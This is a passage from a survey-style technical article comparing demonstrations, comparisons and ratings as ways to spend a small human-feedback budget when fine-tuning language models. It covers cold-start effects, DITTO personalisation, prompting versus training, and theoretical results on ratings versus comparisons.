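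At the smaller budgets in their full performance curves, more data sometimes made a model worse, and the order of the five splits fluctuated from one budget to the next. The fluctuations were strongest for instruction following with Llama and for mathematics with Qwen 2.5. Most points come from a single training run, so the fluctuations could be noise rather than real changes in which split is best. When Wang and colleagues extended their analysis of Llama models down to 1,000 examples, the regions still widened with model size and carried over to larger models, but less clearly.

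The two groups also trained their models differently, which makes their small-budget results hard to compare. Raghavendra and colleagues went through the demonstrations twice. Wang and colleagues usually went through them once, with a lower learning rate that made each update about a fifth as large, so Wang's models had probably learned much less from 1,000 demonstrations. The number of examples at which mixtures become the better choice may therefore depend on the training settings as well as the data.

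Results at larger budgets give some indirect evidence about the cause of the crossover. If demonstrations had a much higher floor than mixtures, the gap between them should have persisted as the budget grew. Wang and colleagues instead saw the gaps between splits narrow beyond 5,000 examples, which suggests that the floors were close on most of these tasks. The modest gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found from mixtures in mathematics are consistent with this. The narrowing could also come partly from the scoring, since Wang and colleagues scored summaries by their overlap with a reference text, which may miss improvements that people would notice.

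The evidence for including at least some demonstrations is stronger. When Wang and colleagues studied unequal prices, they left out the comparisons-only split because it consistently did worse than the others. This result comes from a separate set of runs and supports the cold-start finding, though the data and tasks were largely the same. Spending the whole budget on demonstrations seems to be a smaller mistake, and at the smallest budgets it may be the best choice.

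Training at those budgets may also do harm. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, using the winning summaries for SFT and then the pairs for DPO. The model's summaries beat the reference 41% of the time before training but only 20% after training on 230 pairs. The rate recovered to 42% only with 6,000 pairs and reached 53% with 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small amount of data can damage an ability the model already has, and that improving it takes more. Wang and colleagues observed a similar dip in summarisation with Qwen models of every size they tried.

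The other two models in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment could hardly summarise before training, so they had little room to get worse, but they barely improved with up to 769 pairs. On helpfulness, models trained on up to 769 of the best human comparisons also barely changed. A team with fewer than 1,000 examples should therefore compare every trained model with the untrained one, as well as comparing the splits with each other.

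### Starting from a finished assistant

Many teams now adapt an assistant that its developer has already trained on demonstrations and comparisons, instead of starting from a base model. The cold start should matter less for them, because the assistant can already answer in steps.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested several training methods on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, all already trained as assistants. SFT used the reference solutions to GSM8K problems. DPO and SimPO used comparisons between the model's own answers, made without human judges. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its length. The figures below are the percentages of GSM8K test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format.

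| Parameters | Before training | After SFT | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

For the 1.5-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models, SFT beat DPO and SimPO. For the largest model, SFT added only 0.6 points, while DPO added 8.0 and SimPO 10.0. The ranking of demonstrations and comparisons can thus change with model size even when the budget stays the same. DPO also worked without prior SFT on the task, which supports the idea that a finished assistant has less need for demonstrations before it can learn from comparisons.

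However, the reversal seems to have more to do with the format of the answers than with mathematics. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when a lenient program looked for the answer anywhere in the text, but only 10.7% when the answer had to appear in the required form. At 7 billion parameters, the lenient program would raise the SFT model's score by 3.9 points to about 80.3% and lower the SimPO model's by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, nearly closing the gap. A team whose users don't care about the exact format would have little reason to prefer either model.

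The differences also depended on the task. The trained versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only about half a point on a harder set of mathematics problems and on tests of general reasoning. All of these versions had been trained on GSM8K problems. Both studies of budget splits likewise tested models on the kind of data they had been trained on, so neither shows how to divide a budget for a general-purpose assistant.

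Both of those studies used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Li's experiment suggests that this choice made little difference at 3 billion parameters. Scores from LoRA and from training the whole model differed by 0.3 points for SFT and 1.6 for DPO, and SimPO scored the same either way. The DPO difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Li lacked the resources to repeat the comparison at 7 billion parameters, where the ranking had reversed.

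The choice of preference method seems to matter less than the number of methods would suggest. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li tried 19 alternatives to plain DPO with five runs each. None was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026) separated the SFT step from the preference step and also found that the exact score an algorithm computes was not the main difference between methods. Teams can reasonably start with DPO and spend their effort on the data.

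The small-model test looks riskier for finished assistants. Li warns that method rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer do not predict rankings at 7 billion, whereas Wang and colleagues found that good splits usually carry over to larger models. These findings are compatible because Li ranked methods used on their own, while Wang and colleagues looked for a broad range of acceptable mixtures. But Wang and colleagues worked with pretrained models, and none of these studies varied both the budget and the split for a finished assistant.

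Further training may bring little benefit. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026) examined how it affects a model's existing abilities. In models that could already follow instructions, small amounts of additional SFT or reinforcement learning caused little forgetting and little improvement, and larger amounts had mixed effects. A team adapting a finished assistant should reserve money for demonstrations mainly when the task needs a format or way of working that the assistant does not already use. The team can usually find this out by trying a handful of prompts.

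## Training on a handful of examples from one person

Someone who wants an assistant to write emails in their own style may be willing to supply four or five examples, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 at which mixtures with comparisons began to beat SFT alone. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposes DITTO, a method for getting more out of so few examples. The person provides only demonstrations, usually fewer than ten, and the model generates the material for comparisons.

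### From four demonstrations to 2,560 comparisons

DITTO works as follows:

1. Run SFT on the demonstrations, and stop early so that the model picks up some of the style without memorising the texts.
2. Have the model write several new answers to each demonstrated prompt.
3. Treat the person's text as better than every one of these answers, and treat answers from later versions of the model as better than answers from earlier versions.
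4. Train the model on batches of these pairs with DPO. In each batch, 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against an answer from the current version, 20% set a demonstration against an answer from an earlier version, and 10% set a later version's answer against an earlier one's.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model.

In the main experiments, the model wrote 10 answers per demonstration and replaced them with a new set every 10 steps. Training lasted 40 steps, so there were four sets. With four demonstrations, each for a different prompt, the model wrote 160 answers in total, which made many pairs available.

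| Sets written so far | Model answers | Pairs of a demonstration and an answer | Pairs of a later and an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 2,400 |

Training draws only about 960 pairs, in 40 batches of roughly 24, so it uses each pair containing a demonstration about five times and never uses most of the other pairs.

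The person has still written only four texts, but the pairs also show the model's current faults. Suppose the person opens emails with a joke and the model keeps opening with "I hope this message finds you well". SFT makes the joke more probable, while DPO on these pairs also makes the stock phrase less probable.

Some of the generated pairs will label the worse text as the better one. The person's text should be better than the model's on average, but not necessarily every time. Later versions of the model are not always better than earlier ones, and in one test the model was slightly worse after the second round of training than after the first.

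When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the model's answers at the start instead of refreshing them during training, DITTO's win rate against other methods fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. The old answers probably show mistakes that the model has since stopped making. Leaving out the pairs of later and earlier answers lowered the win rate by only two points.

### Results against SFT and prompting in 2024

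Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, for each of 20 authors. Ten were students who had written emails and blog posts, and ten were journalists. They trained each copy on seven of its author's texts, and GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to a real text by that author.

They also ran a study with 16 people. Each person wrote two emails for each of two tasks, often by editing a draft from GPT-4. They then saw pairs of emails for two new tasks and chose one from each pair, without knowing which method had produced which email. The figures below show how often each method's emails were chosen over those of the other methods.

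| Method | Student writing | News articles | Study with 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the user | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | not tested |
| Mistral, SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| Mistral, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

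DITTO's win rate, averaged over the two sets of authors, was about 12 percentage points higher than SFT's, 33 points higher than that of Mistral with examples in the prompt, and 18 points higher than that of GPT-4 with the same examples. The lead over GPT-4 on student writing was not statistically significant.

Most of the improvement came from the first few demonstrations. On student writing, the win rate was about 12% higher, in relative terms, with three demonstrations than with one, and about 15% higher with seven than with one. DITTO took 15 minutes on seven demonstrations, compared with two minutes for SFT. It also made the model lose some of its general abilities, and a model trained to write like a student sometimes refused to write programs. Switching off the added parameters for programming requests stopped these refusals.

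### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues also tested demonstrations against comparisons. One of them wrote four emails and then judged 500 pairs of model outputs. They used DITTO to train one model on the emails and DPO to train others on up to 500 of the comparisons.

Even 500 comparisons between outputs from the original Mistral did not help the model catch up with DITTO. Comparisons between outputs from a version already trained with SFT on the four emails did help, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO.

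The style of the emails may explain why. They were invitations to lab mates for an ice cream social, written with capital letters, slang and deliberate misspellings such as "EYE SCREAM". The original Mistral would rarely write like that, so the annotator had to choose between two conventional emails. Preferring the shorter one teaches the model to be brief but nothing about the jokes. After SFT, some outputs match the style better than others, so the annotator's choices can teach the model about it. This resembles the cold-start problem in mathematics.

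The four demonstrations were also much cheaper than the 500 comparisons, which would cost less only if one demonstration cost more than 125 times as much as one comparison. At the times assumed for the hypothetical project, four demonstrations take about an hour and a half to write, while 500 comparisons take nearly 17 hours.

However, this result comes from one person, who had helped invent DITTO and supplied both kinds of feedback. The style was also unusually easy to show and hard to convey by choosing between drafts. Someone who just wants shorter emails might need far fewer comparisons. Each win rate was based on only 20 pairs of outputs, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points near 50%. The test stopped at 500 comparisons, and the curves may cross above that number.

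### Collecting one format and training on another

In DITTO, people provide demonstrations but the training loss uses comparisons. A team can therefore collect the kind of feedback its annotators give well and convert it into the kind the model needs. Banerjee and colleagues did the reverse, using the winners of comparisons as demonstrations. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), a model turns the items a user chose and rejected into a written summary of the user's preferences.

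Demonstrations can also be used to train a reward model without any human comparisons. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, alternate between two steps. First they adjust the reward model to score the demonstrations higher and the language model's own outputs lower. Then they train the language model to get a higher score, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. As the outputs improve, the reward model has to distinguish them from the demonstrations by subtler differences.

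The method did better than SFT in tests with a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model on general chat. It also beat SPIN, an earlier method that pairs demonstrations with the model's own outputs. These tests used large public datasets, though, and the theory gives little assurance for a handful of examples. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the objective computed from $N$ demonstrations differs from the ideal one by at most

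$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the range of possible rewards and log-probabilities. At 95% confidence, the bound is $0.014\,C$ with 10,000 demonstrations but $0.51\,C$ with seven. If a method like this works with seven texts, it is because the model already knows a good deal about how people write.

Raghavendra and colleagues used their demonstrations only for SFT, so their crossover results reflect what SFT can extract from demonstrations, which may be less than the demonstrations contain. If a method like DITTO also extracts more than SFT at larger budgets, comparisons would become worthwhile only at a larger budget than those results suggest.

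### Putting the examples in the prompt

A person with five examples can also skip training and paste them into the prompt of a stronger model. In 2024 this did worse than DITTO on average, but with newer models that soon stopped being true.

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* with seven texts from each of 20 authors, again with DITTO on Mistral 7B as the baseline. With the examples in its prompt, GPT-4o beat DITTO in 42.5% of comparisons on student writing and 76.5% on news. Claude 3 Sonnet beat it in 74% and 86.5%, respectively. The news results may be inflated. Claude beat DITTO on news 54% of the time without any examples, and Cho and colleagues suspect its training data included some of the articles.

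Cho and colleagues then improved the prompt with an idea borrowed from DITTO. The model drafts an answer to a prompt that the person has already answered and explains how its draft differs from the person's text. The draft and the explanation then join the examples in the prompt. This raised the win rates against DITTO to 53% and 82.5% for GPT-4o and to 79.5% and 91.5% for Claude, with most of the improvement coming from the explanations. Both models are much stronger than Mistral 7B, and they did not train either one on the seven texts, so the results favour a strong model with a good prompt over a weak model with good training. They don't show that prompting is better than training for a given model.

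A written description of the person's preferences can replace the examples or accompany them. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) had a model infer a description from a few texts, use it to write a new text, compare the result with the person's own text, and revise the description. They scored outputs from −2 to 2 by how well each one matched the true preferences.

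| What the prompt contained | Average score over four models |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | −1.00 |
| Inferred description | 1.07 |
| Examples | 1.37 |
| Inferred description and examples | 1.49 |
| True description | 1.83 |

With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, the inferred description did about as well as the examples (1.35 against 1.32) and needed about a tenth as many tokens. Sixteen human judges preferred the description and examples together to examples alone 69% of the time. But the experiment used simulated people who followed short lists of instructions, such as to use emojis or be sharply critical. A real person's style is harder to put into words. In the DITTO study, prompts that people wrote for themselves did slightly worse than their examples, even though many participants were PhD students with prompting experience.

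Small models make less use of what is in the prompt. When Cho and colleagues tried their method on Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the models kept writing in the style of the failed drafts. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on five texts per simulated user, along with rules or profiles in various forms. The best kind of prompt differed between models, and for one model it left out the user's texts. Training the models to extract lasting rules from feedback and apply them beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 1.6 points. That training used data from many users, so a new user would not have to provide it.

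Training an 8-billion-parameter model on one person's texts still has an advantage over prompting. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni et al., 2026) compared SFT for each author with putting five excerpts in the prompt. When the model wrote titles for research papers, their overlap with the real titles was 0.461 after SFT and 0.372 with prompting, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt held only five excerpts, so SFT may have used more text. The paper's own method estimates how SFT would change the model's predictions and applies that change without altering the parameters. It scored 0.440 on the same task.

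Even with more text, training can teach a model how a person talks better than what they know. *InterviewSim* (2026) simulated public personalities with an 8-billion-parameter model. Compared with putting 100 answers in the prompt, training on about 1,375 answers per person raised personality similarity from 74.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised the share of answers that contradicted the record from 13.8% to 16.6%.

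Even recent models often fail to pass for the person. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models from late 2025 three product reviews by one author and asked for a fourth. They picked the 100 authors with the most consistent styles and used a program that judges from style whether two texts have the same author. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews passed as the author's in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5's in 2.5%, and the other four models' in 1.5% or fewer. Detailed instructions about style made little difference for most of the models.

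Gemini led, but it also copied extensively from the examples. Under each type of prompt, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences from them word for word, whereas the people who wrote the reviews in the examples repeated only 58 between one half of their reviews and the other. A team that tests personalisation by similarity alone could therefore reward copying.

These results look much worse than those of Cho and colleagues, whose judge picked Claude's best imitations over the author's real text slightly more than half the time. The tests probably measure different things. GPT-4o chose the text that seemed closer to a few samples, while the program had learned from many Reddit users to detect habits that a reader may not notice. For someone who wants help with emails, a reader's judgement is more relevant. Gupta and Ishihara tested only prompting, so we can't tell from their results whether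 training the same models on the three reviews would have come any closer.

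## Ratings or comparisons

Comparisons may overtake demonstrations as the budget grows because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. That reason doesn't apply to the choice between ratings and comparisons, since both are judgements of existing outputs. If the better of these two formats changes with the budget, there must be another cause, such as a bias that affects one format more than the other.

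### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The tasks included estimating how much of a box a circle fills, estimating distances between cities, and scoring advertising taglines for a product. Each task went to 100 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to answer each question with a number or to see the questions in pairs and pick the one with the larger answer.

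The researchers turned the numerical answers into choices by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions, which put both formats on the same scale. They then calculated the share of choices that were wrong, counting a tie as half an error. Taglines have no correct order, so the "error" for that task is how often workers disagreed with each other.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), the later version of this work, revises several of the figures, some heavily. The table gives comparisons first and ratings second.

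| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time, 2014 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 98 s / 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 305 s | 84 s / 144 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s | 251 s / 342 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparisons had lower error than ratings in all seven tasks. In the revised figures, they had lower error in every task except taglines, the one most like judging a chatbot's answers. The gap for city distances shrank from 29 percentage points to 3, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

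The times are for the whole task, and the comparison version probably required fewer answers because it showed the same questions in pairs. If each question appeared in one pair, a worker gave either 16 distances or 8 choices, at about 9 seconds per distance and 10.5 seconds per choice. On the same assumption, a choice took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a numerical answer across the seven tasks. Comparisons may have looked faster mainly because there were fewer of them.

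### Subtracting two ratings is not a comparison

If ratings and comparisons are equally noisy, ratings provide everything that comparisons do and more, because anyone can put two ratings in order afterwards. Asking for comparisons is useful only if the noise differs.

If one draft is truly a point better than another, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The worse draft then gets the higher rating 24% of the time. Someone who sees the drafts side by side may notice at once that one leaves out the hours. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare things by scoring each one separately and subtracting, which would explain why direct comparisons usually had less error.

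A coarse scale loses more information. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators rate two answers on five-point scales, then say which they preferred and how strongly. Annotators could not declare a tie between two valid answers. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Reward models trained on preferences derived from the ratings performed comparatively poorly.

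### A theorem in which the budget drops out

Shah and colleagues use a model to determine whether the lower noise of comparisons makes up for their carrying less information. Each of $d$ outputs has a hidden quality $w_j$. A rating of output $j$ is $w_j$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison of outputs $j$ and $k$ shows only whether $w_j - w_k$ plus noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, is positive. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, which differs from the Bradley–Terry model in the exact shape of the noise distribution.

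If a team spreads $n$ judgements evenly over the outputs or pairs, and $n$ is large enough, the best achievable worst-case error is

$$E_{\text{rating}} = \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\;\le\; E_{\text{comparison}}\;\le\; b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where $E$ is the average squared error of the estimated qualities. The constants $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on how widely the qualities vary relative to the noise, but not on $d$ or $n$. Rating ten drafts 20 times each, for example, leaves an error of $\sigma_c^2/20$. Doubling the number of ratings halves this error, and doubling the number of comparisons halves both of their bounds.

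The error curves introduced earlier have the same exponent and a floor of zero for both formats. The less noisy format, after adjusting for the constants and prices, therefore has lower error at every large budget. This is the clearest theoretical argument against the ranking changing with the budget, but two cautions apply.

With the constants in the 2014 paper, the upper bound for comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower one, so a team can't use the theorem to work out how much less noisy comparisons must be to beat ratings. The theorem alone also allows the ranking of the two methods to change as the budget grows, since the errors could shift within the bounds. Standard large-sample theory resolves this for a fixed set of outputs, because the ratio of the two errors eventually settles at a constant.

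For outputs of nearly equal quality, that theory gives an error of about $0.79\,\sigma^2 d/n$ for comparisons, which is smaller than the error from the same number of ratings if $\sigma^2$ is below $1.27\,\sigma_c^2$. The difference between two independent ratings would have a variance of $2\sigma_c^2$, so comparisons are more accurate only if seeing the outputs together removes at least 36% of that variance.

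The 2015 version of the theorem also requires enough judgements to compare every pair at least twice, which means 90 comparisons for 10 drafts and 9,900 for 100. Few projects collect nearly that many for all their outputs, and the theorem doesn't rule out a crossover at smaller budgets. It applies only to the quality of a fixed set of outputs, whereas a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged.

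As a check, Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers per format in three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than ratings for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and for the pitch of piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For counting spelling mistakes, the two formats had nearly the same error (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for ratings), but comparisons put the texts in a much better order. A team that needs a ranking might therefore choose a different format from one that needs accurate scores.

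The result for distances is somewhat suspect. The order based on five workers' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true order, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That fits the 2014 error rate for single workers but is hard to reconcile with the revised rate of 20%, and the correlation is the same in both versions.

### When raters are biased

The theorem assumes that ratings are right on average. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. In its setting, a learner has a fixed set of judgements and must choose one answer to each prompt. An annotator's average rating of an answer distorts the true reward but preserves the order of the answers, so the best answer still has the highest expected rating. In the paper's main example, the true reward $r$ lies between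 0 and 1 and the average rating is $r^2$. An answer worth 0.9 gets 0.81 on average, and one worth 0.3 gets 0.09.

The learner averages the ratings of each answer, subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few ratings, and picks the highest result. Ji and colleagues proved that in the worst case this leaves a constant regret, however many ratings the team collects. This happens because, under their model of human noise, extreme ratings are more common than the penalty accounts for, so a couple of them can lift a poor answer with very few ratings above the best one.

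That constant is a floor in the sense used for error curves, but it comes from the algorithm as much as from the ratings. If the penalty is set to suit the shape of the noise, the regret falls towards zero, though few teams would know that shape.

Covering every answer equally also removes the floor, but the distortion then slows learning. Near the bottom of the scale, $r^2$ is almost flat, so answers worth 0 and 0.1 get average ratings only 0.01 apart. Regret in the example shrinks no faster than $1/n^{1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. If comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model on the true reward, their regret bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

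In both cases, the better choice can switch from ratings to comparisons as the number of items grows. For example, if regret fell at exactly these two rates and one comparison left five times as much regret as one rating, ratings would do better up to 625 items and comparisons would do better beyond that. If comparisons do better from the start, they continue to do better as items are added.

We can't use the theory to find the budget at which the better choice switches between ratings and comparisons, because its guarantee for comparisons is very weak at small budgets. For example, with 10 prompts, 10 possible answers to each and rewards between 0 and 1, one constant multiplies the bound by about 22,000.

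The advantage of comparisons disappears when the same distortion affects both formats. For a choice between two answers, with ordinary random noise and equally many ratings of each, Ji and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{n_{\text{rating}}}{n_{\text{comparison}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

where the two numbers are the judgements needed to find the better answer with a given confidence, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the ratings. Average ratings lie between 0 and 1, so ratings need fewer judgements unless their noise has a standard deviation of more than about 2, twice the length of the scale. The limit is the same at every level of confidence, so this case gives no reason to expect a crossover.

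However, the assumptions behind this result favour ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, people who compare the best possible answer with the worst choose wrongly 27% of the time. Real annotators would surely do better on such an easy pair, and comparisons would then need fewer judgements.

| Assumption | Regret with ratings | Regret with comparisons | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
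| Only ratings are biased, and some answers have few ratings | Stays constant in the worst case | Falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Possible, with comparisons winning at large budgets |
| Only ratings are biased, and every answer has many ratings | Falls as $1/n^{1/4}$ in the example | Falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Possible, with comparisons winning at large budgets |
| Both are equally biased | Ratings need fewer judgements unless very noisy | Comparisons need more | No reason to expect one |

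Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are less biased when they compare answers than when they rate them, but they didn't measure the bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* provides a small direct check for bias from the order of the answers. Annotators preferred the second of two answers 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. They also rated the second answer higher more often, 39.3% against 33.9%, so either the second answers were slightly better or the order influenced both formats about equally.

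Comparisons can also mislead. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who give more attention to some pairs than to others, and proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their choices can reverse the true ranking. When attention is low, halving it cuts the information in each comparison to about a quarter. A team that rushes its annotators to get more comparisons could therefore end up with less total information.

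### What comparisons lose by hiding the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a comparison gives only an order. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked how much this costs. They place an interface between the learning algorithm and the person, and it works as follows:

1. The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that are still consistent with the person's answers.
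2. When the algorithm needs the reward for an attempt, the interface checks whether the functions on the list roughly agree about it. If they do, it returns their value and asks nothing.
3. If they disagree, the person compares the attempt with one fixed reference attempt, several times over. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward, so that under the Bradley–Terry model 73% means one point better than the reference.

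With this interface, an algorithm that tolerates small errors in the reward needs the same number of attempts at the task as it would with the true reward. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is and doesn't grow with the number of attempts. In the guarantee for a simple environment, halving the target regret quadruples both the attempts and the comparisons needed, so enough of both can bring regret as low as desired.

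The loss is small when measured in attempts, but it may not be small when measured in human work. The bound on comparisons contains a factor $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest rate at which the probability of a choice changes with reward. If people are nearly certain about some pairs, $\alpha$ is tiny and the bound is huge. It is also awkward to ask a person to compare the same two attempts repeatedly, since they will remember their earlier answer. Wang, Liu and Jin compare human preferences with free access to true rewards, whereas a team choosing between formats would have to pay for noisy ratings.

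Their impossibility results show that comparisons can fail to identify the best behaviour, however many are collected, if people always choose the better attempt or if nobody knows how people's reliability depends on the difference in reward. Error-free comparisons don't record how much better the winner was. A robot needs this information to decide whether to risk an action that sometimes leads to a better route than the safe one and sometimes to a worse one. An unbiased rating would provide it directly. In this situation, if the best kind of feedback changes as the budget grows, it would change from comparisons to ratings.

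### Training on ratings and comparisons

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that ratings can compete with comparisons when the teacher is reliable. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, proposed R4, a method that uses only the order of the ratings, so a rater's "good" doesn't have to be any fixed distance above "neutral". R4 draws one attempt from each rating class and ranks the attempts by the reward model's scores. The loss is the average squared difference between each attempt's rank and its rating. If three attempts have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3$, or about 0.67.

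One experiment compared R4, which learns from ratings, with an older rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons, in six simulated tasks such as walking and running. Every method received the same number of judgements. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others in three tasks and reached significantly higher final rewards in four. A person giving comparisons would have had to watch twice as many attempts, because each comparison shows two, so the advantage of ratings would probably be larger if the budget were measured in minutes.

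The teachers were programs that derived their judgments from the true reward. This favours ratings, because a program sorts attempts into several classes without the inconsistency that makes human ratings noisy. R4 also used its own method to select which attempts to show, although removing its extra selection features made little difference in two of three tasks.

In a small study, eight people gave 100 ratings in each task they did, using between 4 and 12 classes. They often gave different ratings to attempts with similar true rewards, but R4 still learned nearly as well from their ratings as from simulated ones. Participants put the workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. They made no comparisons, so the study can't show which format is easier.

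Bansal and colleagues collected human ratings and comparisons of the same pairs of language model answers and found that the two formats disagreed in about 60% of 500 cases. Three-quarters of the disagreements involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. In 14.2% of all cases, the two formats favored different answers.

People also disagree when they use the same format. As reported earlier, a fourth worker's comparisons matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons match 63.1% of the time. Much of the disagreement between formats may therefore be ordinary disagreement between annotators, though some does seem to come from the format. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while those who rated the answers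 marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each format, using verdicts from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small assistant, and people judged the picks against answers from a reference model.

| How people judged the answers | Gain from the reward model trained on ratings | Gain from the reward model trained on comparisons |
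|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains measure how much more often the chosen answers beat the reference than answers picked at random from the 64. Each format did better when people judged in the same format, though the difference was slight when they rated. So the choice of test could reverse the ranking of the formats even if the budget stayed the same. The budgets also differed. The researchers used 24,600 ratings, which cost \$150, and 46,500 comparisons, which cost \$600 because they requested each one in both orders.

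*HelpSteer2-Preference* is a fairer test because the same human annotators rated and compared the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how accurately the reward models picked the better answer in 2,985 test pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by the strength of the preference | 92.7% |
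| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the gap between ratings and weighted comparisons is too small to matter. Recording the strength of the preference seems to help, which makes sense because it restores some of the information that a bare choice leaves out. However, the annotators rated both answers just before comparing them, and their ratings and comparisons were highly correlated. People who only compared answers might have judged differently.

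Using both ratings and comparisons gave the best result. The model trained on both also had more annotation, but the extra cost may be modest because the annotator has already read both answers. A team that collects comparisons of long outputs could reasonably ask annotators to rate both outputs at the same time.

None of these three training experiments varied the budget, so none could have detected a crossover.

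### Combining the two formats

A team can use both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that learns from both.

The model treats a rating as a comparison between the output and an imaginary neutral output, whose position it learns from the data. A thumbs-up means that the person preferred the output to the neutral one. On this view, ratings and comparisons differ mostly in which pairs people compare.

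That difference matters when a team cares mainly about the best outputs. Raters tend to give several of these full marks, and comparisons can separate them. Fageot and colleagues found that a mixture of ratings and comparisons beat either format alone at the same budget when the order of the top items mattered most and the system directed its comparisons at those items. Ratings can cheaply rule out the poor outputs, which leaves the comparisons for outputs that are close in quality.

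There is little evidence about very small budgets. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons to pick the best few items, and notes that earlier work on such tasks is scarce, especially with small budgets. The theorem also excludes these budgets, so the ranking of ratings and comparisons could still change there, but no study in this group has observed this.

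## Critiques and edits

Ratings and comparisons show how good an answer is but not what is wrong with it. A critique names the fault, and an edit also supplies the replacement. Both usually take longer to give, so their value depends on how much of the extra information a model can use in training.

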